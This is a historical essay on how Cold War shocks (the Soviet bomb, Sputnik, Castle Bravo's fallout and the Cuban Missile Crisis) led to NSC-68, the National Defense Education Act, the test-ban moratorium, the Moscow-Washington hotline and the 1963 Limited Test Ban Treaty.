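On the day he approved the hydrogen bomb, Truman told the State and Defense departments to re-examine American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze, the new head of policy planning at the State Department, supervised the drafting of the resulting paper, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. It called for a large build-up of nuclear and conventional forces. It gave no cost estimate, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* notes that everyone understood the cost would be steep, and that the prospect unnerved Truman.

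Truman received the paper on 7 April 1950. *America's Cold Warrior*, a study of Nitze, describes how Truman approved it only after North Korea invaded the South in June. The budget figures follow the same sequence. Fiscal 1951 began on 1 July 1950, a few days after the invasion.

| Money for the American armed forces | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 1951, planned before the Korean War | $13.5 billion |
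| Immediate addition after the war began | $11.6 billion |
| Fiscal 1951, total voted or requested by April 1951 | $47.6 billion |
| Fiscal 1952, requested in April 1951 | $60.7 billion |

The two earliest figures come from Time magazine's report on the spending bills, and the later ones from Truman's budget letter of April 1951. All are amounts that Congress let the military commit, some of it over several years. Actual spending rose more slowly, to an estimated $19.4 billion in fiscal 1951 and $39.5 billion in fiscal 1952.

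In the nine months between the announcement of the Soviet test and the invasion of South Korea, the Soviet bomb led to a hydrogen bomb programme and a strategy paper, NSC-68, but no great rise in military spending. The war led the government to spend much more, and NSC-68 helped shape how it used the money, because Nitze's case for rearming everywhere was ready when Truman needed a policy larger than the defence of Korea. Spending stayed high after the armistice of 1953. In fiscal 1955 it was still about $43 billion, more than three times the pre-war figure.

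The effects of the Soviet test and the Korean War on American military budgets are hard to separate completely. Burr notes that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve the North Korean invasion. If so, the Soviet test raised those budgets indirectly, by helping to bring about the war.

### Sputnik and the plans that were waiting

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, a 184-pound metal sphere with a radio transmitter, into orbit. Radio amateurs around the world could hear it, so no government could have kept it quiet. A second satellite, weighing half a ton and carrying a dog, followed on 3 November. In December the first American attempt to launch a satellite rose about four feet and blew up on the launch pad. These three events came within nine weeks, so attention had little chance to fade.

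The satellites were harmless, but the rocket that launched them was a version of the missile the Soviet Union had tested in August, which could carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. Americans who had assumed that their country led in every kind of technology now wondered whether its laboratories and schools, as well as its missiles, had fallen behind.

| Measure | Before Sputnik | Afterwards |
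|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | The Atlas missile had top priority from 1955, and Thor, Jupiter and Polaris were in development | Eisenhower ordered more of them, sooner, and approved work on Minuteman in early 1958 |
| Science advice | A committee had met in the Office of Defense Mobilization since 1951 | In November 1957 Eisenhower appointed a full-time adviser and moved the committee to the White House |
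| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | Officials complained of rivalry among the services, but had little in writing | The Secretary of Defense created it by directive in February 1958 to run space and other advanced projects |
| NASA | A civilian aeronautics committee dating from 1915 ran several laboratories | Congress made it the core of a space agency, which opened in October 1958 |
| National Defense Education Act | Bills for student aid and schools had failed repeatedly | Eisenhower signed it in September 1958 |

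The speed of each measure depended more on who had to agree to it than on how much was already on paper. The President could appoint an adviser within five weeks. The Secretary of Defense could set up ARPA on his own authority within about four months, though it had the least on paper of the five measures. The education act had the most on paper but took eleven months.

### How education became defence

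Campaigners had wanted federal money for schools long before the Cold War. The Senate had passed general aid bills in the late 1940s, but the House did not pass them. Southern members feared the money would come with orders to desegregate, Catholics and Protestants disagreed about church schools, and many conservatives thought the federal government would end up choosing textbooks. In July 1957, ten weeks before Sputnik, the House defeated a school construction bill by 208 votes to 203.

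Student aid had its own supporters. Representative Carl Elliott, an Alabama Democrat who had worked his way through college, had sponsored student aid bills for years, and his subcommittee began hearings that August. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare was working on a smaller scheme. Other parts of the later act also had a history. The National Science Foundation had paid for graduate fellowships since 1952 and ran summer courses for science teachers, and the Modern Language Association had spent five years arguing that Americans learned too few languages.

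None of this had much to do with satellites, but Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, later recalled suggesting to its chairman, Lister Hill, also of Alabama, that a House which kept rejecting education bills might accept a defence bill. Hill's hearings in January 1958 featured Teller and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. The final text opened with a declaration that the nation's security required the fullest development of its young people's minds and skills.

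The act authorised about a billion dollars over four years. Students could borrow up to $1,000 a year at low interest, and those who became schoolteachers could have half the debt forgiven. States received matching grants for equipment to teach science, mathematics and modern languages. The act also funded graduate fellowships, language centres, technical training, and tests and counselling to find able pupils. Hill and Elliott directed the aid to individual students and particular subjects, which avoided most of the quarrels over segregation and church schools that had defeated the school-building bills.

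Calling the bill a defence measure got its supporters only part of what they wanted. Hill and Elliott had wanted 40,000 new scholarships a year and the administration 10,000, but Congress removed the scholarships and kept the loans, because many members disliked giving students money outright. The law also left out school buildings and teachers' pay, which had been the main aims of the older campaign. Because this was now a defence programme, borrowers had to swear loyalty and sign a statement that they did not support subversive organisations. Several universities refused to take part on those terms, and Congress repealed the requirement to sign the statement in 1962.

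Congress might have passed a small student-aid law without Sputnik, since more young people were heading for college and the administration itself was interested. The House vote of July 1957 suggests that a law as large as the act would have been hard to pass. The act is therefore good evidence that a shock can help a blocked proposal pass, and that its sponsors may have to drop parts of it to fit the new argument.

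### Eisenhower, the Gaither Report and the missile gap

Five days after Sputnik's launch, President Eisenhower said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He had reasons he could not make public. Since 1956, American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union from above the reach of its fighters, and the photographs showed no sign of a rush to deploy missiles. Sputnik had also passed over other countries without protest, which helped to establish that American reconnaissance satellites could do the same.

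A larger set of demands arrived on 7 November. That spring Eisenhower had asked a panel under Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired the Ford Foundation's board, to assess a plan for fallout shelters. The panel widened its task to the whole of nuclear defence. Nitze helped write its report, which warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959. The panel proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, with $19 billion mainly for missiles, bomber protection and other military measures, and $25 billion for shelters. The panel did most of its work before Sputnik, but the launch drew much more attention to the report, and its main findings soon leaked to the press.

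Eisenhower took some of the cheaper advice, such as dispersing bombers and improving radar warning, much of which was already under way. He turned down the shelter programme and kept the report secret. In January 1958 he asked Congress for about $1.3 billion more for defence for the current year. Sputnik changed what the defence budget was spent on much more than it changed the total. Spending on national defence rose from about $45 billion in fiscal 1957 to just under $50 billion in fiscal 1961, but fell as a share of the economy. Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, so it was hard to call him soft, and no new war like Korea forced him to spend more.

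Eisenhower's calm left him open to political attack. Senator Stuart Symington, the columnist Joseph Alsop and then Senator John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap", a coming period when the Soviet Union would have many more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Their warnings had some basis in American intelligence estimates of 1957 and 1958, which allowed for as many as 500 Soviet missiles in the early 1960s. The estimates reflected what Soviet factories could produce rather than missiles anyone had seen, but Khrushchev's boasts about his rockets made them more believable. Eisenhower could not fully rebut the claim without revealing the U-2 flights.

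Reconnaissance satellites began returning film in August 1960. By September 1961 the official US estimate had fallen to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers that could fire missiles at the United States, and later evidence indicated that the true number was at the bottom of that range or below it. Kennedy, now President, had campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The United States was in fact ahead, but his administration still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

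### The new science advisers and arms control

Sputnik helped the missile builders, but it also gave their critics access to the White House. Eisenhower met his science advisers on 15 October 1957. Their chairman, Rabi, who had been Fermi's co-author in 1949, proposed a full-time presidential adviser, and Eisenhower chose James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Until then, Eisenhower had heard about nuclear testing mainly from Strauss, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and from scientists who agreed with Strauss. Two of them, Teller and Lawrence, had visited in June to argue for more tests.

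In January 1958 the National Security Council asked for a technical study of whether the United States could safely stop testing. Hans Bethe, a physicist whom Teller had failed to recruit for the Super in 1949, led the group, which included members of Killian's committee and officials from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission. According to the text published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the group could not agree whether a halt would be a net military advantage. But it thought a network of monitoring stations could detect most explosions, with small underground ones the main difficulty. In April Killian's committee advised that a test ban would, on balance, favour the United States. Eisenhower now had his own scientific advisers to counter Strauss and Teller, and within weeks he proposed that Soviet and Western experts work out how to police a ban.

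## How did the Castle Bravo test put a test ban on the agenda?

People began demanding an end to nuclear tests after Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it governed for the United Nations. Bravo dropped radioactive debris, or fallout, on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. The demands had gone on for four years when Eisenhower proposed talks on policing a test ban in the spring of 1958.

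### What went wrong at Bikini

The bomb's designers expected about six megatons and got 15, a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* traces the error to the fuel, a lithium compound in which only 40 per cent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. The designers had not realised how much the rest, lithium-7, would add to the yield. Neutrons from the explosion turned the lithium-7 into extra tritium, which fuses very easily.

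The miscalculation may not have caused the disaster. In *Castle Bravo*, an official study, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) point out that Los Alamos had warned the test's scientific leaders on 18 February that 15 megatons was possible. They also think that six megatons would have contaminated the same islands, because a seven-megaton test that April made a cloud almost as large. Much of the damage came from the reef, because the explosion threw up pulverised coral and the larger grains fell back within hours. Bravo's planners wanted detailed measurements, so they put the bomb on land instead of on a barge in deep water. They had also decided against moving nearby islanders beforehand, a step the Pacific naval command considered politically undesirable.

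Fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles away, the same day. The Navy evacuated the residents two days later, and some of them developed burns and lost their hair. In all, the Navy evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen. The Rongelap people could not go home until 1957.

The Atomic Energy Commission hoped to say very little about this. On 5 March its information director proposed a statement for use only if reporters asked. *Draft AEC-DOD Statement* (Salisbury, 1954) said there was no sign that anyone had received enough radiation to become seriously ill. But TIME's *The Atom* reported that a Marine corporal on Kwajalein, where the ships brought the evacuees, had already written to his mother about the flash and the radiation victims. After a newspaper printed his account, the commission confirmed the evacuation on 11 March and said everyone was well.

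Nobody in Washington yet knew about the Lucky Dragon, a tuna boat with a crew of 23. It returned to the port of Yaizu on 14 March with sick men and a radioactive catch, and the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* broke the story two days later. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) places the boat 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the Navy had drawn to keep out spies rather than to protect against fallout. The US government then made the area ten times larger.

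Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, told reporters on 31 March that the wind had shifted. The task force's weather officers complained that he had misrepresented a good forecast. In answer to a question, Strauss also said that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city, which alarmed people far more than his reassurances calmed them. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Many Japanese regarded him as the hydrogen bomb's first victim, while American doctors blamed his death on an infection from his many blood transfusions.

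Bravo fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but officials knew about the harm well before the public did. They used the delay to prepare an account, which failed because they didn't control all the witnesses.

### Was there a test ban proposal before Bravo?

No government had a draft treaty in March 1954, though a few insiders had already considered stopping tests. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi suggested in 1949 would have ruled out hydrogen bomb tests. In 1952 Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer urged Secretary of State Dean Acheson to postpone the first American thermonuclear test, and Bush hoped to use the delay to seek an agreement with Moscow. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), they also feared that Soviet scientists would learn a lot from the debris. The fear was reasonable, since the British later worked out the key to hydrogen bomb design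 from the debris of a Soviet test.

The closest thing to an active proposal came from Thomas Murray, one of the five atomic energy commissioners. The *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), a secret government list, records that he asked Eisenhower on 5 February 1954, 24 days before Bravo, to consider a moratorium on large tests. Such a moratorium would have been fairly easy to police, because nobody could hide a multi-megaton explosion in the atmosphere. But it was still only a suggestion, and no one had settled which tests counted as large, how long a halt should last or what would happen if a country cheated.

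On 2 April India's Prime Minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, publicly called for a "standstill agreement" on test explosions while talks on ending production and stockpiles continued. Rajeshwar Dayal, India's representative at the United Nations, sent the proposal to the Disarmament Commission, acknowledging that only the major powers could settle the matter. In his 10 May speech to parliament, *Atomic energy can be used for peaceful purposes*, Nehru said it was not clear to him how a strong speech there would bring about a ban.

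### From banning the bomb to banning tests

In Tokyo's Suginami ward, housewives and fishmongers started a petition that spring. The fishmongers had an interest because customers had stopped buying tuna. Nishimoto (1995), in *Radiation exposure at Bikini Atoll*, describes how quickly the petition spread and how it drew attention to the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom the Japanese had seldom discussed in public. By August 1955 the organisers had counted about 32 million signatures, more than a third of Japan's population.

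| Campaign | What it asked for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islanders' petition to the UN, April 1954 | An end to tests in their islands or, failing that, precautions and compensation | Representatives of the islands' congress |
| Japanese petition, 1954–55 | A ban on hydrogen bombs | About 32 million signatures |
| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, July 1955 | An end to war, with renunciation of nuclear weapons as a first step | 11 prominent signers, most of them scientists |
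| Adlai Stevenson's presidential campaign, 1956 | A halt to American hydrogen bomb tests, with an appeal to others to follow | 42 per cent of the vote, in an election fought mostly on other subjects |
| Linus Pauling's petition, 1957–58 | An international agreement to stop all tests | More than 9,000 scientists |
| Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), from 1957 | An immediate halt to tests by all countries | About 25,000 members by mid-1958 |

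The early appeals mostly called for abolishing the bomb or war itself. By 1957 the leading campaigns had settled on stopping tests, which a government could do without giving up any weapons. Campaigners wanted a test ban as a first step towards disarmament, but many of their supporters just wanted to keep fallout out of their children's milk.

Independent scientists gave the campaigners facts that the Atomic Energy Commission withheld. American officials refused to tell Japanese doctors what was in the ash, so Japanese scientists analysed samples from the boat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who later signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, used their results to work out that much of Bravo's energy came from splitting uranium, which explained why the bomb had produced so much radioactive fallout.

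Stevenson, the Democratic candidate against Eisenhower in 1956, campaigned on the idea. He argued that hydrogen bomb tests were too big to hide. Vice President Richard Nixon called the plan "catastrophic nonsense", and in October the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, endorsed it, which did not help Stevenson. Eisenhower won 41 of the 48 states. The government's secret chronology of its work on a moratorium is dated 21 October, 16 days before the vote, so the campaign had probably prompted officials to review their records.

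### Why Eisenhower's government refused

The demand quickly reached the top of the American government. In early April 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested exploring a halt to testing, and Eisenhower ordered a study. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied at the end of the month that the United States was ahead, and that the Soviet Union could use a moratorium to catch up and then break it.

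On 23 June the National Security Council (1954) decided against a moratorium "at this time". Dulles told the meeting that his committee had wanted the opposite conclusion. It had found a version that would suit the United States, with a halt until January 1956 and an exemption for explosions under 100 kilotons. After that date the weapons laboratories would need to test a small megaton warhead for shooting down bombers. But Dulles expected the Soviet government to see at once that the Americans had designed the terms for their own benefit.

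Strauss added that the Soviet Union could probably conceal tests of up to 50 kilotons. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA and the Secretary's brother, was somewhat more hopeful about detecting them. Eisenhower said he would be the first to endorse abolishing atomic weapons if anyone could guarantee it, but he saw no way to do that.

The administration then tried to keep other governments from raising the subject. When Pierre Mendès France, the French premier, planned to propose a moratorium at the General Assembly that November, Dulles talked him out of it. In May 1955 Dulles approved the position that the United States should stop testing only as part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement with safeguards.

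### The dispute over fallout

The commission published a long statement on fallout in February 1955, almost a year after Bravo. It acknowledged that the test had dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles, but said that the average American had received no more radiation from all tests than from a chest X-ray. Five days before publication, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Strauss had reported removing the references to genetics from the draft because the government knew so little about the subject.

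Much of the later argument concerned strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission that behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's bones. Two chemists, Willard Libby of the commission and Pauling, described the risk differently. Libby stressed how small each person's dose was, while Pauling multiplied the risk by the number of people exposed. If fallout gave everyone one extra chance in 100,000 of a fatal cancer, no individual would notice the added risk, but it would kill about 28,000 of the 2.8 billion people then alive.

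Libby and Pauling disagreed partly about biology. Libby's side thought there might be a dose below which radiation did no harm, while Pauling assumed that harm was proportional to dose, so even the smallest dose did some. Nobody had the data to settle this in the 1950s. Both sides could quote a National Academy of Sciences report of June 1956, which warned that any dose to the reproductive organs could cause mutations but also found that Americans got far more radiation from medical X-rays than from fallout.

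They also disagreed about whether better weapons were worth some deaths, which could not be settled by measurement. Strauss's allies Teller and Lawrence even used fallout as an argument for testing, telling Eisenhower in June 1957 that more tests would let them build a "clean" bomb with very little fallout.

### The Conference of Experts

In March 1958 American intelligence expected Khrushchev to suspend Soviet tests within days. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* records Dulles's suggestion that Eisenhower act first by announcing a two-year halt to American tests after the coming series. Strauss and the Pentagon objected, and Dulles gave way. On 31 March the Soviet government announced its suspension. It had just finished a test series, so stopping required little sacrifice, but the United States looked bad because it was about to begin a long series in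 the Pacific.

With his new science advisers in favour of a ban, Eisenhower proposed technical talks in late April, which separated the question of whether anyone could police a ban from the question of whether to have one. Scientists from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, and agreed on a control system:

- About 180 posts would watch for explosions, roughly 170 of them on land and ten on ships. They would stand about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake regions and farther apart elsewhere.
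- Each land post would have instruments for sound waves, radio signals and ground tremors, and would collect radioactive dust. Aircraft would take air samples too, with foreign observers aboard when they flew over a country's territory.
- Inspectors would visit the site of any tremor that the posts could not identify.

A test ban was weakest on underground tests, because their only initial sign was a ground tremor, which an earthquake could also cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported the experts' estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look like a deep explosion of about five kilotons. A team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one. The experts based these figures on a single underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in 1957.

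The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The pause would start on 31 October, when treaty negotiations would open. Both countries hurried to test before the deadline. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then neither country tested again for almost three years.

### How the moratorium ended

The last American tests before the deadline undermined the experts' agreement. Data from underground shots showed that explosions made weaker tremors than the experts had assumed, which meant that many more earthquakes could be mistaken for a bomb of a given size. The White House published the finding in January 1959. Soviet negotiators, who thought they had a settled technical basis for a treaty, suspected a trick. Then American physicists calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off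 in a huge underground cavity.

*Seismograph diplomacy* describes how stations around the world used instruments with different ranges, which made their records hard to compare. Better instruments might have helped, but they would take years to install. Meanwhile, diplomats were arguing about how many inspections each country must accept. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted about 20. The two sides came closest to agreement in early 1960, while discussing a treaty that would leave out the smaller underground tests. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down a U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit that might have resolved the remaining differences collapsed. By June the Soviet government was disavowing its own scientists' plans for joint seismic research.

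The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Kennedy restarted American underground tests in mid-September, and at the end of October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

### Did the movement or the scientists bring about the moratorium?

Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) gives the main credit to the protest movement, and officials' own words are good evidence for this. In August 1958, when Teller's colleagues argued for new weapons, Eisenhower replied that world opinion had more power than hydrogen bombs to make the United States follow certain policies. The records of 1954 also support Wittner. Within weeks of Bravo, Dulles and Eisenhower were looking for a way to agree to a halt in testing, even though the military case for one was weak.

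Benjamin Greene's *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate* (2007) explains the timing better. Greene argues that Eisenhower was interested in a ban from 1954 but heard only from scientists who opposed it, and would not overrule them. Public pressure was already strong in 1956 and 1957, but policy changed only after Eisenhower had other advisers. Robert Divine's *Blowing on the Wind* (1978) attributes much to fallout fears, but also covers the diplomatic manoeuvres Eisenhower and Dulles used to respond to them. Toshihiro Higuchi's *Political Fallout* (2020) treats the argument over risk as the important event, because it decided whether people would accept a small dose of radiation spread over the whole world.

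These accounts fit together fairly well. The movement made testing politically harder for the American government, and the new advisers gave Eisenhower a technical reason to stop. Neither account explains the Soviet suspension of March 1958, which hastened the American decision. The movement also had little influence on Khrushchev, who faced neither voters nor a free press when he resumed testing.

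### One long window or several short ones?

Nine years passed between Bravo and the limited test ban of 1963, too long for one policy window. The window that Bravo opened in Washington lasted less than four months, until the National Security Council's decision of 23 June 1954. Stevenson's campaign briefly opened another in 1956. The window that produced the moratorium opened in the winter of 1957–58, after Sputnik had changed who advised the President, and it was closing by the summer of 1960.

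Fallout remained a problem for much longer than any of these policy windows stayed open. An oil spill ends and is cleaned up, but each new series of tests put more strontium-90 into the air, and scientists could measure it in milk. Campaigners could therefore keep the subject in the news without another incident like the Lucky Dragon. The moratorium weakened them for a while because it stopped fresh fallout and made the problem look half solved.

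Negotiators also used the years between windows to improve the proposal. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban only atmospheric tests, which would stop most of the fallout and avoid the dispute over earthquakes and inspectors. Khrushchev turned it down. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made a similar offer two days after the Soviet tests resumed in September 1961, this time without international inspection, and Khrushchev refused again.

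## What did the Cuban Missile Crisis change?

Khrushchev refused a ban on atmospheric tests for the third time in August 1962, but agreed to one a year later, after the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war over Cuba. Three measures often credited to that crisis had been proposed before an American plane photographed the missiles: the test ban, a direct line between Moscow and Washington, and a treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America.

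### Thirteen days of slow messages

A U-2 photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. Kennedy saw the evidence two days later and told the public on 22 October, when he announced a naval blockade. His advisers had six days to prepare in private, so the crisis fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event only loosely, because the definition requires policymakers and the public to learn of the event at almost the same time. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

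Kennedy and Khrushchev had trouble negotiating because their letters took so long to arrive. *Time* reported that some exchanges took up to seven hours. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which first hinted at a deal, took about eleven hours because the American embassy in Moscow had to translate it, encode it and send it in sections. A second letter with stiffer terms came over the radio the next morning, before Kennedy had answered the first. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) notes that Khrushchev resorted to Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled handing his coded cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

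The leaders also learned how little they controlled. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot. Fyodor Burlatsky, a former aide to Khrushchev, said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Khrushchev had ordered his forces to do nothing provocative, and that he could not explain the attack. Soviet officers later acknowledged that commanders in Cuba had fired without Moscow's approval. Kennedy knew nothing of another danger that day, aboard the Soviet submarine B-59.

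### The hotline

Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, had described the need for fast communication two years before the crisis. His article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) began with several novels about accidental war. He especially admired Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, in which the American and Soviet governments bargain at the last minute after a general sends bombers towards Russia. Schelling pointed out that an accident can start a war only if somebody decides to attack because of it. A leader might do so after a false alarm if he thought the other side was about to strike and that striking first would give him an advantage.

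Even after both sides realised their mistake, each might keep its forces on high alert because whoever stood down first would be exposed to attack. Schelling therefore wanted "facilities for quick negotiation" so that both could stand down at the same time. In another essay from that autumn, reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), he argued that such cooperation did not require trust, since two enemies can both want to avoid a war that neither intends.

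Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*, took a simpler version to a much larger audience. In March 1960 he published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev proposing a direct telephone line, and he later pressed the idea on Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Khrushchev in person. According to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*, a presidential task force recommended a hotline in 1961, but the military and the State Department did not approve.

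The idea of a hotline appeared in official papers before the crisis, as FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* shows. In September 1961 an American disarmament programme listed "failure of communication" among the risks that a commission should study. On 18 April 1962 the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in a draft treaty on general disarmament. The Soviet Union added a similar clause to its own draft on 16 July. The two governments agreed on the idea three months before the crisis, but both had included it in plans for complete disarmament that neither expected the other to accept.

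On 12 December 1962 the United States took the communications link out of that package. Its working paper for the Geneva disarmament conference listed several ways to reduce the risk of war that governments could adopt separately. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020), this surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the crisis. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

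The hotline between Washington and Moscow used a teletype, which printed messages, because Kennedy feared that heated words over a telephone might lead to war. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as a backup. The agreement cost little, involved no inspectors and did not need a vote in the Senate. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

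The hotline is the clearest case of the crisis changing policy, and no other explanation fits its timing as well. It addressed a communication problem that both leaders had just experienced, and within six months the Soviet government agreed to the measure on its own, after previously tying it to general disarmament.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was less useful than its inventors hoped. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the two governments exchanged twenty messages on it, which helped them arrange a ceasefire, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used it to threaten military action. Henry Kissinger used it in 1971 to put pressure on Moscow over the war between India and Pakistan. By then ordinary diplomatic channels were about as fast. Simon and Simon think that leaders kept using the hotline because doing so signalled that they wanted the other side to trust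 the message.

### The test ban text of August 1962

The idea of banning only atmospheric tests came from John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who suggested it in January 1959 as a way to keep testing underground. Dulles told him it was politically impossible, because the Soviet Union could blame the United States for abandoning a comprehensive ban. But Eisenhower's offer that April was close to McCone's plan, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

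By the summer of 1962 a comprehensive test ban looked somewhat easier to police. Project VELA, a Pentagon research programme, had found that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions than the United States had estimated in 1959. Soviet negotiators had said at the time that the American figures were wrong, but the data were so secret that American scientists took years to find the mistake.

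On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two draft treaties. The first would have banned all nuclear tests, with the number of inspections to be negotiated. The second exempted underground tests and required no inspectors. The Soviet government quickly rejected both, but the second draft was very close to the treaty it signed a year later.

| | American-British draft, August 1962 | Treaty signed in August 1963 |
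|---|---|---|
| Tests banned | In the atmosphere, above it and in the sea | In the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
| Underground tests | Allowed if no debris left the country | Allowed if no debris left the country |
| International inspectors | None | None |
| Explosions for engineering work | Allowed if the three original parties agreed | Banned in the same places as weapon tests |
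| Withdrawal | On listed grounds, such as another country's tests, after a conference | On three months' notice, if extraordinary events endangered a country's supreme interests |

### How many inspections?

The crisis first revived the prospect of a comprehensive test ban. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, after refusing any for the past year. He said that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat on 30 October that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. Kennedy welcomed the concession in his reply, but the American position was eight to ten inspections a year.

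Negotiators met in New York in January 1963. Kennedy had authorised William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to settle for five inspections, but the Soviet side would not go above three. The governments also had not agreed how large an area a team could search or who would choose the site, and Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have produced a treaty.

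The two sides also understood the numbers differently. American officials had arrived at twenty by assuming that inspectors should visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors, and they lowered the figure as the estimate of tremors fell. Khrushchev regarded any inspection as a political concession. In March he told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one" and that Western scientists wanted to bring in spies. Soviet police had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had passed military secrets to the West. Some American officials did value inspections as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

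Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review* and a founder of SANE, tried to clear up the misunderstanding. He had first visited Khrushchev in December 1962 as a go-between for Pope John XXIII, and he went back in April 1963 with Kennedy's encouragement. By Cousins's account, Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections, and that the Americans had then made him look foolish by demanding eight. When Cousins reported this, Kennedy said that he and Khrushchev were in much the same position, since both had hard-liners at home who treated any concession as weakness. Cousins urged Kennedy to make a dramatic offer of peace before the Soviet leadership settled on a tougher line.

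### The American University speech and the Moscow talks

Kennedy and Macmillan had meanwhile written to Khrushchev proposing to send senior envoys to Moscow. He agreed in early June. On 10 June, at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, announced the talks, and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. The speech included some of Cousins's language. Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt.

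On 27 May Senator Thomas Dodd, a Democrat who had opposed a comprehensive ban, joined Hubert Humphrey and 32 other senators in a resolution calling for a ban on tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. The resolution showed Kennedy that a limited treaty could probably pass. A comprehensive one would have faced opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had argued in April that only energetic testing "in all environments" would keep the United States ahead.

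On 2 July Khrushchev announced in East Berlin that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Averell Harriman, for the United States, and Lord Hailsham, for Britain, met him on 15 July. They raised the comprehensive ban first, but he withdrew his offer of inspections, so they turned to the limited ban. They politely put off the non-aggression pact.

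Negotiating the details took ten days. Harriman gave up the exemption for peaceful explosions in return for a withdrawal clause, which the Senate was likely to demand. The Atomic Energy Commission had hoped to dig a new Panama Canal with nuclear explosives. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House aide, had already pointed out that this could take hundreds of explosions and would make a test ban meaningless. The three governments signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

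### The campaign for ratification

The treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Kennedy appealed for support on television the day after the negotiators agreed on the text, and on 7 August he met Cousins and others to plan a campaign. Cousins recalled hearing that letters to Congress were about fifteen to one against the treaty. A Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban placed advertisements and recruited business leaders, scientists and clergy, while the White House courted doubtful Republicans. The campaign could build on nine years of public concern about fallout.

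In Louis Harris's polls, unqualified approval of the treaty rose from about half of Americans in July to about 80 per cent in September. The campaign probably helped, but the polls don't show how much of the rise came from it rather than from the treaty's signing and the president's support.

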